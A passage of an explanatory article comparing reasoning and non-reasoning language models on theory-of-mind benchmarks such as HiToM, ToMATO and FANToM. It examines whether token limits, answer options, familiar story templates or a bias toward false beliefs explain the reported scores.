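| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 67.4 → 72.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 75.4 → 77.5 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 68.0 |

Reasoning helped in every pair on ToMBench, hurt in every pair on ToMATO, and gave mixed results on HiToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and programming does not fully carry over to social reasoning.

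On HiToM's first-order questions, the reasoning model did better in all five pairs, though only by about a point for Qwen3-8B. The losses came on harder questions, such as fourth-order ones, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%. Working out what a teacher knows takes only a first-order judgement, so these losses matter less for implicature than the totals suggest. On ToMATO's first-order questions about what a character knows, however, reasoning lowered accuracy by three to five points in the DeepSeek and Qwen3 pairs.

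Oddly, DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well on fourth-order questions as on first-order ones (65.0%). A shortcut may explain this. In the pepper story, any chain of beliefs ends at the place where the pepper was when someone in the chain first left. A fourth-order question about four different characters must include Sophia or Jacob, so the answer is always the blue bottle. A model could get all of these questions right by naming an early location, without following anyone's beliefs. Some HiToM stories include characters who lie, which would make the shortcut less reliable. But the problem seems to be common, since *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that simple shortcuts can solve many existing theory-of-mind tests.

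### Did the models run out of room?

Gong and colleagues attribute the failures to long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, well above its scores with thinking off or with unrestricted thinking.

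But they also limited responses to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text averages roughly four or five characters per token, so the limit is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, where R1's errors are concentrated. Many of those responses probably stopped before reaching an answer. If so, long responses were wrong because the limit cut them off, and the results provide little evidence about whether long reasoning is bad.

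This would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B early helped so much, since it guaranteed an answer. Another of their remedies, which ends the reasoning when the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, has the same effect. On HiToM, it raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 57.1% to 70.1%. On ToMATO, it raised Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 70.0%, almost the same as with thinking off.

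The remedy made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, which suggests that this model usually finished in time. If so, its results are the fairest comparison in the study. Thinking raised its HiToM score by 9.4 points and lowered its ToMATO score by 1.8 points.

The result for o3 is harder to judge because Gong and colleagues don't say whether the limit applied to it. If it did, higher effort would have left less room for the answer. Effort made little difference on ToMBench and ToMATO, but that fits either explanation, since easier questions need less reasoning. The limit doesn't explain the shift towards literal readings of "some", because that shift appeared in reasoning texts that had finished.

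Gong and colleagues also removed the answer options from HiToM. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with thinking on rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off fell by about five points. They argue that reasoning models look for an option they can justify instead of working out the answer. Their paper includes reasoning in which a model does this. But checking a long list of options also uses tokens, so some of the gain could come from fewer responses being cut off at the token limit. Rerunning the test with a much higher limit would show how much.

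Step-by-step prompting helped the general-purpose models on HiToM, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports two sets of starting scores. Its text gives 66.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 52.5% for Qwen3-32B with thinking off, while its main table gives 69.4% and 58.6%. The gains are 2.9 and 6.1 points with the table's scores, half as large as with the text's.

### Changing the wording

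A model may do well on a famous test because it has seen many versions of it. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) raised this problem after another researcher concluded that language models performed about as well as nine-year-olds. The models failed when the test stories were changed slightly, such as by making a container transparent.

In early 2026, another group of researchers tried similar changes on GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, running Claude with thinking on and off. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it himself. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes", and the model has to say what he believes is in the box. A right answer earned full marks only if the reasoning was also right.

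Thinking helped Claude when the wording was unfamiliar. Across the 14 altered questions, it earned 10 points with thinking on and 7 with thinking off. GPT-5 earned 9.5, and the other two models earned 9 each. On the original kind of story, known as the Sally-Anne test, Claude made no mistakes in either mode.

The researchers interpret this as greater robustness, meaning that the models more reliably find a solution they could already reach. One reason is that Claude, with thinking off, first answered that Jake would expect shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reconsidered and said that Jake would expect toys because he had put them there himself.

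They also point out that earlier models improved when a prompt told them to take a character's perspective first. If a prompt is enough, the ability must already be in the weights, and reasoning models now seem to take this step without being told. Finally, they rely on Yue and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable. Yue and colleagues saw the resulting narrower range of solutions as a drawback, but these researchers suggest it may be a strength when the goal is a dependable answer.

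Evidence from general-purpose models supports them. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, found that altering the stories lowered the scores of six open models and that step-by-step prompting recovered some of the loss. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights and no reasoning training. They found components that track when a representation, such as a person's belief or a photograph, no longer matches the world. Much of what a model needs for these stories therefore seems to come from broad training, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has machinery specific to beliefs.

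There is still little evidence for robustness, because fourteen questions are very few and Claude with thinking off is not a base model. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure the size of the effect. They suggest comparing reasoning models with their base models using pass@k, though lucky guesses would inflate the scores on most belief questions.

The FANToM test reduces this problem by requiring a model to correctly answer every question of a given type about a conversation. In 2025 results that the researchers reuse, GPT-4o did this 11.1% of the time on the strictest measure, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did it 44.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 37.9%. But the smaller reasoning model o3-mini never exceeded 1.9%, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee this kind of consistency.

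### When nobody is mistaken

Nearly every model failed two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, where the flower is in plain view, so he should look for it on the suitcase. No model got this one right. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

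The researchers think these stories are hard because they require picturing the scene. Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised the famous test and gave the usual answer. Other scores in the 2025 results also suggest this. ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of an older belief test, includes characters with false beliefs and characters with true ones. The table shows accuracy (%).

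| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on those about true beliefs, so its average barely changed. It seems to have become more inclined to assume that someone in the story is mistaken. A test with only false beliefs would have shown a 37-point gain. Longer reasoning doesn't always produce this bias, since o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort and lost almost nothing on false ones.

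### Training on belief questions, and knowing when to ask them

Developers can also train models directly on belief questions. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways to do this. Untrained models averaged 45.5%. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised this to 66.7%, and reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning reached 67.0%, so free-form reasoning added almost nothing. Reinforcement learning reached 74.2% when the models first wrote a rule linking what a character perceives to what the character does.

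A model that answers questions about beliefs well may still not consider other people's beliefs unprompted. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues divide theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to consider another person's mind, and then drawing the right inference. They argue that most tests cover only the second step. A HiToM question names the person whose belief matters, but nothing in "Some students passed" indicates that the listener should consider how many exams the teacher has marked.

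With thinking on, Qwen3-32B answered 77.5% of HiToM's first-order questions correctly, far above chance. But in the test by Kou and colleagues, its answers barely changed with what the speaker knew. The two tests differ in many ways, but the model can evidently work out what a person knows when asked, though it rarely seems to do so when the only cue is the word "some".
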